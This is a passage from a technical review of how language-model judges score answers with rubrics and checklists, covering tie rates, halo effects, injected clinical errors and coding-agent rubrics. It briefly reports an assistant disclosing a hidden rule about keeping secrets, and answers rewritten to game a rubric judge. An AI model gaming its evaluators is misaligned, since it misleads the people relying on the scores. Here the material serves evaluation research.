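Another possible explanation is that the two trace prompts gave judges similar criteria. Without the rubric, judges had to consider coherence, accuracy, richness of information and synthesis, and give one score from 1 to 10. With it, they had to give four scores from 1 to 5 on nearly the same qualities. On whole traces, the comparison therefore mainly tests the effect of scoring each quality separately and on a different scale.

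Changes in separate scores can also cancel out. In one trace about tax rates, the injected error was a made-up finding that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their rate. A judge that treats this claim as doubtful should lower the accuracy score, but the rubric also rewards specific facts and numbers, such as this figure. If accuracy falls by a point and richness of information rises by a point, the average stays the same and the judge fails on the pair. The researchers do not report the individual scores, so it is unclear how often this happened.

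A second team in the NTCIR-19 competition, whose judge scored one quality per request, found that reversing the order of the rubric's criteria changed scores far more than rerunning the same prompt did. The team now averages the scores from both orders.

Shortening the text had a more consistent effect than adding a rubric. Judges did better on single passages or steps than on whole texts in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 34 points. But this set-up is easier than judging in practice. For traces, the judge reads the steps so far and rates only the next one, so the test singles out the step that contains the error. A judge checking a new trace would have to rate every step and could raise a false alarm on each. Judges did better with the whole text on some errors, such as a report that drifts off topic.

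### How much of the gain could come from ties

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often the two copies tied or how often the faulty copy scored higher, so a success rate of 57% could mean very different things. A judge with that rate might score the faulty copy higher in the other 43% of pairs, which is little better than guessing, or it might tie on all of those pairs. The researchers also did not test harmless edits.

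A variant of the earlier estimate for GPT-4-Turbo puts limits on the possibilities. The judge again always succeeds when it notices the error, but otherwise it either ties or prefers each copy equally often. If *w* is its success rate, *n* the share of errors it notices and *t* the share of ties among the rest, then:

*w* = *n* + (1 − *n*) × (1 − *t*) / 2

Gemini's success rate on single passages of reports was 56.9% with the rubric, so it noticed between 14% of the errors (if it never tied) and 57% (if it tied whenever it noticed nothing). Without the rubric, the range is 0% to 23%. For GPT-5.4, the ranges are 11% to 55% with the rubric and 0% to 35% without. Each judge's two ranges overlap, so the published figures do not prove that either judge noticed more errors with the rubric.

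However, the rubric would have failed to help only if it had removed nearly all ties, which is unlikely. With the tie rates of the imaginary judge described earlier, 66% for one score and 33% for an average, Gemini would have noticed 7% of the errors without the rubric and 35% with it. GPT-5.4 would have gone from 21% to 33%, so about half of its gain would remain. On whole reports, GPT-5.4 would have gained nothing at the same tie rates. These rates are only an illustration, but they show that the single-passage results are stronger evidence for the rubric than the whole-report ones.

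The trace results also suggest that averaging does not automatically break ties. With the rubric, the judges averaged three or four scores for traces as well, and most did no better than without it. Qwen3-32B did not score the original higher in any of the 140 whole traces, with or without the rubric, so it probably gave the two copies the same average almost every time.

### When one impression affects every score

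Averaging breaks fewer ties when the scores move together. People who grade essays often let a general impression influence all of their separate scores, which psychologists call the halo effect. Judges do this too, and it changes how much an error costs. If an error lowers one score by *d*, and each of the other scores falls by a share *h* of that amount, the average falls by

*d* × (1 + (*K* − 1) × *h*) / *K*

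If a judge scores four qualities and takes two points off accuracy alone for an error, the average falls by 0.5 points. It falls by 1.25 if the judge also takes one point off each of the other three qualities, and by 2 if it takes two points off each. This spillover can make an error easier to see in the average. Spillover can also hide an error, if the answer's other strengths keep the judge from lowering the accuracy score.

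*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges usually kept their verdict when the meaning of the criterion was reversed. The test used the same 1,000 medical conversations and answers with both versions of the criterion, so the verdicts should have reversed too. They did for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such a high failure rate.

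One remedy for spill between scores is to ask for each score in a separate request. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried this on 125 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which graders mark on five skills. Sunkavalli measured spill as the correlation between a judge's five scores after subtracting what the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and each skill's difficulty would predict. With separate requests, the median correlation across six inexpensive judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges had lower correlations.

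This was an exploratory test that Sunkavalli added after the planned experiments. The measure also depends on how it is calculated. The same human graders had correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in another. The essays contained no injected errors, so the result does not show that separate requests help a judge catch more mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges with human ratings on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs. Their main conclusions about whether cheaper classifiers can replace such judges held both when the judges read one criterion at a time and when they read the whole rubric.

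Sunkavalli also compared five separate scores with one overall score on the same essays. Changing the format shifted the judges' strictness by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, making some judges harsher and others more lenient. A pass mark that works for one format may be wrong for the other, even with the same judge and answers.

### Stated requirements and false alarms

A rubric can also tell a judge what counts as an error without asking for scores. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026 by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, separates the effect of such instructions from the effect of giving the judge source material. It uses 166 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the errors that AI systems made when answering questions from retrieved passages. The errors were not planted, and 33 of the answers have none.

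The researchers tested all 16 combinations of whether to include the question, the source passages and a set of requirements sorted by type, and whether the checker was the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash or a small program that tests whether the source supports each claim. They then calculated how much each of these four factors contributed, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added.

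The language-model judge found 32 percentage points more of the marked errors when it had the source, which accounted for the whole gain in detection. The requirements mainly reduced false alarms, by 3.59 complaints per error-free answer. Adding the question improved neither figure.

The researchers had not predicted this division. Before the run, they forecast that, of the four factors, the source would contribute most to detection and the choice of checker almost nothing. The checker contributed 0.181 and the source only 0.105, because the small program, when it had no source, marked every claim as unsupported and so caught every error. The researchers then worked out the split for the language model alone. This split is a plausible reading of the data, but nobody has yet tested it as a prediction.

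Another weakness of the detection figure is that a second language model decided whether each complaint pointed at a marked error. On a larger sample from the same collection, the source raised detection by 26 points under this method but lowered it by 3 under a stricter rule based on quoted text. The researchers consider the stricter rule misleading because it gives credit for quoting a passage without identifying what is wrong with it. The false-alarm result does not have this problem, since every complaint about an error-free answer is false, but it comes from 33 answers, one judge and one run.

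The pattern agrees with the corrected FBI results, in which the rubric mostly stopped GPT-4-Turbo from lowering scores for unrelated reasons. The RAGTruth test also suggests that requirements might reduce detections when the judge doesn't have the source. They raised the detection rate by 1.5 points when the source was present and lowered it by 10.7 points when it was absent. Without a source, the judge had little to check the answer against, and some of the errors it had "found" were probably matched by chance among its many complaints.

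More detail does not always reduce false alarms. In a separate test on instructions whose requirements a program can check, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a list of 25 types of requirement. Detection rose by 7.7 points, but the false alarm rate rose by 19 points, so Youden's J fell by 0.11. Asking the judge whether an answer met every requirement in the instruction, instead of whether it was good, was simpler and worked better. It reduced the share of met requirements that the judge wrongly flagged from 55.3% to 40.5%.

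### Citing evidence and restating the rubric

Kumar and colleagues also tried two additions to the judge's instructions. The first was to number the sentences of the source and require a citation for every complaint. On the RAGTruth answers, this cut false alarms by 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the detection rate barely changed, from 92.7% to 92.2%. The researchers had predicted a cut of at least 25%. Still, the change is easy to make, and a person can check a complaint faster when it cites a source sentence.

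The second addition had the judge restate the source in its own words before giving a verdict. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665 on 500 pairs of summaries, each with one sound summary and one containing made-up content. The researchers had expected the restatement to help with long documents.

As a control, the researchers had the judge restate the rubric at similar length, and the result was about 0.645. The gap between the two kinds of restatement is small enough to be due to chance, so the rubric may not be the cause, and writing a long passage before the verdict may be enough to make the judge worse. Either way, having the judge repeat its criteria did not make it apply them better.

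## Checklists written for each question

A checklist is a list of yes-or-no questions, called items. The judge answers each item, and a formula turns the replies into a score. Unlike a general rubric, a checklist can include an item on a single step of one problem, such as the subtraction in the egg example.

Checklists often bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings, though not for every judge or task. There is much less evidence on whether they help judges catch errors. The evidence is clearer on how accurately judges answer single checklist items. The best judges tested in 2026 answered them about as well as trained people, while weaker judges made many more mistakes. Judges also made many more mistakes when they had to answer several items at once about a long record.

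### From a task to a score

A language model usually writes the checklist items, either from the question alone or from the question and a reference answer. Sometimes experts write them instead. The judge then checks the answer against each item, either all in one request or in a separate request per item.

Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, present a software library that covers ten checklist methods and give a general formula for combining the replies. If item *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then:

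score = (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

With equal weights, this is just the share of items that received a yes.

For the faulty answer "5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 17 = 47. There are 47 eggs left", a checklist might work like this:

| Item | Weight | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer multiply 5 by 12? | 20 | Yes |
| Does it subtract 17? | 20 | Yes |
| Is the final result 43? | 60 | No |

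The weighted score is (20 + 20 + 0) / 100 = 0.40. With equal weights it would be 2/3, or 0.67. If the pass mark is 0.5, the answer fails with the original weights but passes with equal weights, even though the three replies are the same.

Long checklists dilute errors, as averaged rubrics do. With 20 equally weighted items, one changed reply lowers the score by only 0.05. Overlapping items have the opposite effect, because one mistake can change several replies. A judge might also reply no to the second item above because 60 minus 17 is not 47. The score would then fall to 0.20, or 0.33 with equal weights, although the answer still contains only one mistake.

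### How CheckEval, TICK and RocketEval build their lists

Three well-known methods differ at every stage of this procedure. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people choose the qualities to grade, such as fluency, split each into parts, such as grammar and readability, and write a first question for each part. GPT-4o then adds variants, such as a more specific question about the spelling of names based on "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" A filtering step removes duplicates and questions that stray from the original quality. The list is the same for every text, so CheckEval is closer to a detailed rubric than to a checklist for one question.

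TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write a new checklist for each instruction. RocketEval (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a new checklist for each question, but is designed to let a small, cheap model do the judging.

| | CheckEval | TICK | RocketEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the items | People's criteria, expanded by GPT-4o | The instruction | The question and a reference answer |
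| One list covers | Every text of the same kind | One instruction | One question |
| How the judge answers | Yes or no, several items per request | Yes or no | Yes or no, adjusted for the judge's confidence |
| Weights | Equal | Equal | Fitted to existing annotations |

Fitted weights bring the scores closer to the annotators' grades, which is useful if the annotators graded carefully. But if they tended to overlook wrong units, an item about units would barely predict their grades and could get a low weight. The score might then change little even when the judge catches the error.

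### Items that contain the answer

When a model writes checklist items from a reference answer, it can include information from that answer. The third item in the egg checklist, "Is the final result 43?", only requires the judge to compare two numbers, whereas "Is the final result correct?" would require it to work out the result itself. A gain over holistic scoring may therefore come from the reference rather than from splitting the grade into parts. To separate the two effects, a test would also have to give the judge the same reference without a checklist.

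A checklist item can include the expected answer even when no reference answer is supplied. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to consider possible answers while writing some of its checklists. For the derivative of 2*x*² + 5*x*, its ordinary checklist included an item on whether the response applied the power rule correctly, while the more specific checklist included one on whether the response reached 4*x* + 5. A judge using the more specific item depends on GPT-4o's answer being right.

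Such items can also be too narrow. A solution that adds 12 five times is correct, but a strict judge would reply no to "Does the answer multiply 5 by 12?"

### Agreement with human ratings

Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval, a common method in which the judge gives each quality a numerical score. They used 12 judges and two collections of texts with human ratings. On summaries, CheckEval increased the correlation with human ratings for all 12 judges, by between 0.01 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.27 for Mistral Small. On chat replies, CheckEval increased the correlation for ten judges, but Mistral Small's fell from 0.58 to 0.47. CheckEval also raised the average agreement between judges by 0.45. This makes scores depend less on the choice of judge, but it doesn't show that the judges are right.

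Wei and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, reached a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences when used as a judge with RocketEval, at less than a fiftieth of the usual cost in large comparisons. The correlation appears to be for rankings of whole models rather than grades for single answers, so mistakes on individual answers may have averaged out.

Zhou and Tan tested their version of TICK on 100 pairs of answers with a known preference. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. They did not report how the same judge did on these pairs without a checklist, so the result doesn't measure what the checklist added.

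Furuhashi and colleagues compared judging with and without checklists. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, varying the length and level of detail, and gave them to eight judges. The judges chose between answers in 885 pairs and rated 250 single answers from 1 to 5, evaluating every case ten times. With a checklist, the judge went through the items and then gave its own overall verdict, so no formula combined its replies. Without one, it explained its reasoning before giving a verdict.

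When comparing pairs of answers, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, out of the seven options tested. When judging single answers, none did worst without a checklist, and half did worst with the plainest one. No way of writing the checklist was best for every judge and task, although GPT-4o did best on both tasks with more specific items that included likely answers.

The researchers also tried using the checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type in the pairwise test, and in none of the 48 for single answers.

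When the researchers removed checklist items one at a time, they found that about 40% of the items in unhelpful checklists had lowered the judge's agreement with the human ratings. Yet when they read a sample of these items, they considered over 85% usable, and many matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. The human ratings were themselves inconsistent, with correlations between raters of only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. If a checklist helped the judge notice an error that the raters missed, agreement would fall, so low agreement doesn't show that a checklist failed.

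### Telling a good answer from a polished one

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test that is closer to error detection because the right choices are known. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer tends to look better.

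To make the largest group of these pairs, the researchers searched for an instruction that was similar to the original but different. The correct answer was a weaker model's response to the original instruction, and the wrong answer was a more polished response to the similar one, taken from an existing collection. For a smaller group, GPT-4 wrote wrong answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect. The researchers dropped candidate pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly and checked the rest by hand.

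They also tried an early method similar to the checklist, in which the judge writes its own criteria for the instruction and then uses them to choose between the two answers. In another version, the judge first writes its own reference answer. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose correctly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| What GPT-4 used | All adversarial pairs | Answers to a similar instruction (134 pairs) | GPT-4's flawed answers (47 pairs) |
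|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 73.1% | 64.2% | 76.6% |
| General rules | 80.8% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Rules and its own criteria | 82.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| Rules and its own reference | 82.6% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| All three | 82.8% | 85.4% | 72.3% |

Most of the improvement came from a few fixed rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first. Criteria and references together added only another 2 points. The criteria helped more when the wrong answer addressed a different instruction, presumably because they restate what the user wanted. On GPT-4's flawed answers, the score fell by about 4 points with the criteria, but that is a difference of only two pairs.

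These results are now mainly of historical interest. The two answers in each pair also differ in many ways besides the error, so LLMBar cannot show whether a judge would mark down an otherwise good answer for one mistake.

### Hints about one particular answer

A checklist item written in advance can direct the judge to check the subtraction, whereas a program that has read the answer can report that 60 − 17 is 43, not 47. Such a report is a hint, because it identifies an error that the judge would otherwise have to find.

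*Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) tested such hints on programs in COBOL, an old language that many businesses still use. Experts first studied errors that IBM's judges had missed, such as failing to check whether a file operation succeeded. The researchers then wrote a checker that recognises over 30 types of error and adds its findings to the judge's prompt. They tested four judges on 100 new programs, which a language model had written with deliberate errors.

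Without hints, the judges found about 45–53% of the errors. With hints, they found 63–94%, depending on the judge and the prompt. A later version of the paper reports a smaller improvement, from 45–63% without hints to 48–74% with them.

The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. With hints, the judge that reached it, gpt-oss-120b, repeated only 67% of the problems it had found without them. If those problems were between 45% and 53% of the total, it missed 15% to 17% of the total and could have found at most about 85%. Another language model matched the two sets of findings and may have missed some repeats, but the gap between 85% and 94% is large.

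All of these percentages probably overstate the share of errors found, because the total leaves out errors that both the checker and the judge without hints missed. A judge could also raise its score by copying the hints without reading the code. Because every program contained errors, the test could not measure false alarms on correct programs.

Fandina and colleagues found that judges given hints repeated only 45% to 70% of their original findings. They think the hints drew attention away from other problems. An ordinary checklist might also draw attention away from errors it doesn't cover, but they did not test one in this experiment.

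### Applying an item correctly

Even a well-written checklist fails if the judge answers its items wrongly. Suppose a judge wrongly replies "no" to 5% of the items that a sound answer satisfies. If these mistakes are independent, a rule that fails an answer for any "no" on a ten-item list would reject about 40% of sound answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Averaging the replies penalizes each mistake less, but a sound answer with one mistaken "no" then gets 0.9, the same as a faulty answer with one justified "no".

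In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on hard checklist items. They began with 20,685 items that people had written or checked, and unedited answers from a range of models. Four judges assessed all the items in each checklist together, and the researchers discarded the items on which all four agreed. The judges then assessed each remaining item separately. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, two stronger models read the judges' explanations and decided the label. The researchers dropped the items on which these two models disagreed, which left a hard set of 1,452.

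GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on the easy set and 0.56 on the hard set, not far above chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0.56 on the hard set, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.83. o3 had the best result, 0.85, but it was also one of the two models that decided the labels.

About five in six of the original items were left out, mostly because the judges agreed on them, so these figures don't describe everyday accuracy. The labels matched human decisions on 85% of a sample of 160 items, so a judge that always agreed with people would probably score around 0.85.

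*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by having people label all 2,458 items and by not choosing items because judges disagreed on them. Of the items, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern records of AI agents writing software. The coding records average 49,400 tokens (pieces of text), about seven times the length of the reports. The researchers removed about 6% of the source items because they were ambiguous or impossible to check. Two groups of people independently labelled the rest, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the others by rechecking the evidence.

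The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the 18 judges and for the human labellers, measured against the final labels.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.947 | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.917 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.914 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.516 | 0.617 |
| People | 0.945 | 0.905 |

The best judges score nearly as well as the people on both kinds of task, although the human scores may be a little too high if the final labels drew on the same people's decisions. The small Qwen model does well on reports but falls far behind on coding records, where it may have to combine evidence from many steps.

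In one example, adapted from a real case, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant's hidden instructions forbade revealing such keys or mentioning the rule. The assistant refused but gave the rule as its reason. For the checklist item, the judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, and missed that it had disclosed the rule.

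Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two common mistakes. Some judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, which leads to missed errors. Others added requirements that the item did not contain, which leads to false alarms. In the egg problem, a judge would make the second mistake if it replied no to "Is the final result 43?" because the answer left out the word "eggs". GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding records, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient.

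Telling the judge to be strict has mixed effects. On coding records, an instruction to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but the accuracy of Kimi, the strongest of the six judges compared, also changed a lot.

The three leading judges mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. Even so, a majority vote among four judges was right only 69.5% of the time on the disputed items that Pan and colleagues had people label, compared with 79.9% for the best single judge. Repeated votes by one judge helped in Peng and colleagues' test, but the benefit mostly levelled off after three to five votes.

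### One item at a time or the whole list

Giving a judge the whole checklist in one request is cheaper but can make its verdicts less accurate. In a comparison by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 when it assessed each item separately and 0.70 when it assessed them all at once. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.70. Having the judge explain its reasoning before each verdict raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points in both formats.

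This comparison is biased towards separate requests, because the researchers kept only items on which judges disagreed when they saw the whole list. The labels for the easy set also came from separate requests. Peng and colleagues, who did not select items this way, found only small and mixed effects on research reports, but on coding records all six judges lost accuracy once a request contained four or five items, often by more than 10 points. Lee and colleagues, whose summaries and chat replies are much shorter, saw no noticeable difference in a pilot test. Text length may explain why the results differ, and separate requests are the safer choice for long records.

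### Verdicts that follow from the wording

Some of a judge's verdicts can be predicted from the criteria alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, from September 2026, trained a small classifier on the text of individual criteria and the verdicts Qwen2.5-7B gave when applying them. Without seeing the questions or answers, the classifier predicted verdicts on new criteria better than chance for both medical conversations and research reports, and scored above 0.8 on some measures.

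Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording of the requirements, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. Most medical answers might advise seeing a doctor, for example, while few give the exact starting dose of a drug. The result therefore does not prove that the judge ignored the answers, but it does provide a useful baseline. If a classifier that has never read the answers matches the correct labels as often as a judge does, the judge's accuracy is no evidence that the judge reads them.

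A more direct test kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each of 493 medical conversations, a language model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected verdict on both answers in only 37.7% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. Qwen2.5-7B is also weak by current standards, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.65 on Pan and colleagues' easy items, so a stronger judge would probably do better with the same criteria.

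## Errors that no criterion mentions

Suppose an answer to the egg problem gets every sum right but adds that fresh eggs keep for a year at room temperature. No item on the egg checklist mentions storage, so a judge that answers every item correctly gives full marks. A judge asked for one overall score might deduct marks for the false claim.

Tests on medical answers suggest that such gaps are common. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Fail* that 58% to 89% of injected clinical errors, depending on the benchmark, left the rubric score unchanged. Doctors had written the criteria for two of the three benchmarks. There is much less evidence that giving a judge a list of criteria makes it catch fewer errors.

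### Two ways a list can hide an error

The scoring rule can hide an error that the judge notices. If the score is the share of items that received a yes, it stays at 100% even when the judge notices and mentions the storage claim. Changing the formula would fix this, but it would not help if the list had led the judge to check only the sums and never consider the storage claim.

An experiment could test whether a checklist draws the judge's attention away from errors it doesn't cover, or whether the judge notices those errors but the scoring formula leaves them out. Researchers would inject one error into each answer, write a checklist that covers it, and then replace the relevant item with an equally long one about something else. The judge would work through the altered list and name any other problems it saw. In a control run, it would name problems without a list. If it named the injected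 error equally often in both runs, only the formula would be keeping the error out of the score. If it named the error less often with the list, the list would be drawing its attention away. Repeating both runs on answers with harmless edits would show whether either one produced more complaints regardless of errors.

None of the studies in this section ran that experiment. In the FBI study, when GPT-4-Turbo missed an error, its explanation mentioned a mistake less often with the rubric than without it. The judges in Fandina and colleagues' study dropped some of their own findings when given hints. Both results are consistent with a loss of attention, but neither isolates errors that the criteria left out.

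### How much coverage a list needs

Whether a list helps overall depends on its coverage, the share of injected errors that its criteria could catch. If *c* is coverage, *v* the detection rate for covered errors and *u* the rate for uncovered ones, then:

detection = *c* · *v* + (1 − *c*) · *u*

Take some made-up numbers. A judge with a list catches 80% of covered errors and 5% of uncovered ones, and the same judge catches 45% of all errors with holistic scoring. The list does better only if

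*c* > (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.53

so it has to cover about 53% of the errors to break even. At 35% coverage, the judge would catch 31% of the errors with the list, and at 80% coverage it would catch 65%.

The break-even point depends heavily on *u*. If the judge still penalised 20% of uncovered errors, the list would need only 42% coverage. If it penalised 45% of them, as it does without a list, any coverage would help.

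Comparing raw detection rates ignores false alarms, which can make a list look worse than it is, as it did for the rubric in the FBI study. Suppose the judge penalises 20% of harmless edits with holistic scoring and 5% with the list. Youden's J is then 0.25 for holistic scoring and 0.75 × *c* for the list, and the break-even coverage falls to 33%.

How many errors a rubric covers also depends on which errors the test contains. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric as a sample of everything a task requires, and separate mistakes in choosing the criteria from mistakes in applying them. They had an AI agent write criteria for programming tasks, and a judge applied these to 7,291 proposed code changes without running any code. About 83% of the time, a change that passed the tests scored higher than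 a change for the same task that failed them, counting ties as half. The failures occurred naturally and were not planted, and many probably broke a requirement that the agent could foresee. Some defects appeared only when the code ran, and a rubric that a judge applies only by reading cannot cover those.

### Thirteen kinds of clinical error

Farrow and colleagues chose errors without regard to what the criteria covered. They drew up 13 types of error from research on medical AI and revised them after feedback from a panel of clinicians. The types include wrong doses, missed reasons not to give a drug, invented studies, and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care.

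OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. For each answer, two other models separately selected the error types that could apply, and an error type was used only if both selected it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then injected one error without reference to the criteria. A program checked that the edit was small enough (a dosage error could replace at most six tokens), and a language model checked that the error was present, fluently written and able to affect diagnosis or treatment. Edits that failed were retried once.

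Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Most disagreements involved four types of error where the harm is less direct, such as invented evidence for a claim that was already true.

The researchers used three benchmarks. HealthBench consists of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, each worth between −10 and 10 points. HealthBench Professional covers tasks that clinicians bring to an AI system, and LiveMedBench uses real cases from the internet. The judge was GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional and GPT-4.1 for the other two. It assessed each criterion in a separate request.

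| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Faulty copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

In almost every tie, no verdict changed. The pairs in which the faulty copy scored higher indicate how noisy the scores are. If random changes in verdicts raise and lower scores equally often, the errors themselves lowered the score in only about 20% of HealthBench pairs, 9% of LiveMedBench pairs and 3% of HealthBench Professional pairs.

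Because the judge considered one criterion at a time, these results don't measure its attention. It was never asked about the rest of the answer, so an error that no criterion covered could change the score only by accident.

### Which errors the criteria caught

On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three error types. The table leaves out one error type, failure to ask for needed information, which had only six pairs.

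| Injected error | Original scored higher | Tie | Faulty copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not urgent enough | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Missed reason not to give a treatment | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Too urgent | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% |
| Omitted step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Conclusion too broad | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% |
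| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

The AI judges mostly didn't mark answers down for wrong doses and thresholds, although every reviewer who saw such an error said it could change the patient's care. A doctor writing criteria can foresee that chest pain calls for urgent advice, but it is much harder to foresee which of an answer's many numbers will be wrong.

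Farrow and colleagues measured coverage by having three language models decide whether each question-specific criterion concerned the content that the error changed. By majority vote, the models judged the criterion relevant in 1,170 of 14,374 pairs of criterion and error (8%). That is about 0.6 relevant criteria per injected error, so at most 61% of the errors can have had one. For answers that were not urgent enough, 76% of the questions had at least one relevant criterion, which fits the high detection rate.

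Some of GPT-4.1's ties must come from criteria it misapplied rather than from missing criteria, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the same criteria. On a similar set of 2,039 pairs, Gemini gave the original the higher score in 39.8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 30.8%. Gemini was much better at penalising unsupported extra diagnoses, which GPT-4.1 caught no better than chance. Ties were still the most common result for all three judges in this comparison.

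Adding criteria is not enough if they don't concern the error. Questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the original answer won only 68% of the untied pairs for the fifth of HealthBench questions with the most criteria, compared with 88% for the fifth with the fewest. Many of the extra criteria apparently broke ties at random.

A separate test comes closer to deleting the relevant items. It used long lists of criteria, generated from research abstracts, to score pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a collection of medical questions. On the 195 hardest pairs, GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher in 77% of cases with the full lists. After the researchers removed every criterion that checked a specific fact, the figure fell to 47%, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. The removed criteria made up 79% of the lists, so part of the rise in ties may come from having fewer criteria.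 The answers in each pair also differed by more than one error.

### What targeted criteria and retrieval recovered

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies on subsets of HealthBench. In one, they turned each of the 13 error types into a criterion. With these criteria, the judge caught 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of needlessly urgent advice and 61.8% of wrong treatments. The gain on invented evidence looks very large, since the judge had penalised it in only 18.8% of pairs under the original criteria. There may have been almost no gain on wrong treatments, because the judge had already penalised 60.5% of them, though the samples and counting rules differ.

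With the targeted criteria, the judge also penalised sound content. It often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The test also favoured these criteria because the researchers knew which types of error they had injected, whereas people who write criteria for ordinary use don't know which types to expect.

The other remedy was a program that split each answer into claims, searched the web for each one and checked whether the results supported it. The researchers applied it to 380 pairs that had tied under the original criteria, leaving out errors of omission. It selected the injected error for checking in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors.

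However, it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, because nobody had verified that the originals were error-free. If all of them are false alarms, a rule that rejects any answer with an unsupported claim would have a balanced accuracy between 0.61 and 0.72 on these pairs. The original criteria were at chance on the same pairs, so the rule would be an improvement, but it would reject more than half of the sound answers.

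### Do rubrics backfire on adversarial answers?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), makes a stronger claim than Farrow and colleagues do. It says that rubrics raise accuracy on standard samples but lower it on adversarial ones, because listing what matters lets judges ignore everything else. The claim comes from *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested answers rewritten to exploit a rubric, not answers with injected errors.

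Li and colleagues took 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task, with one answer in each pair known to be better, and had a language model write a rubric for each pair. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the worse answer to seem to fit the rubric better, without changing its meaning. Six judges scored the answers with and without the rubric. The table shows how much the rubric changed the judges' accuracy, in percentage points.

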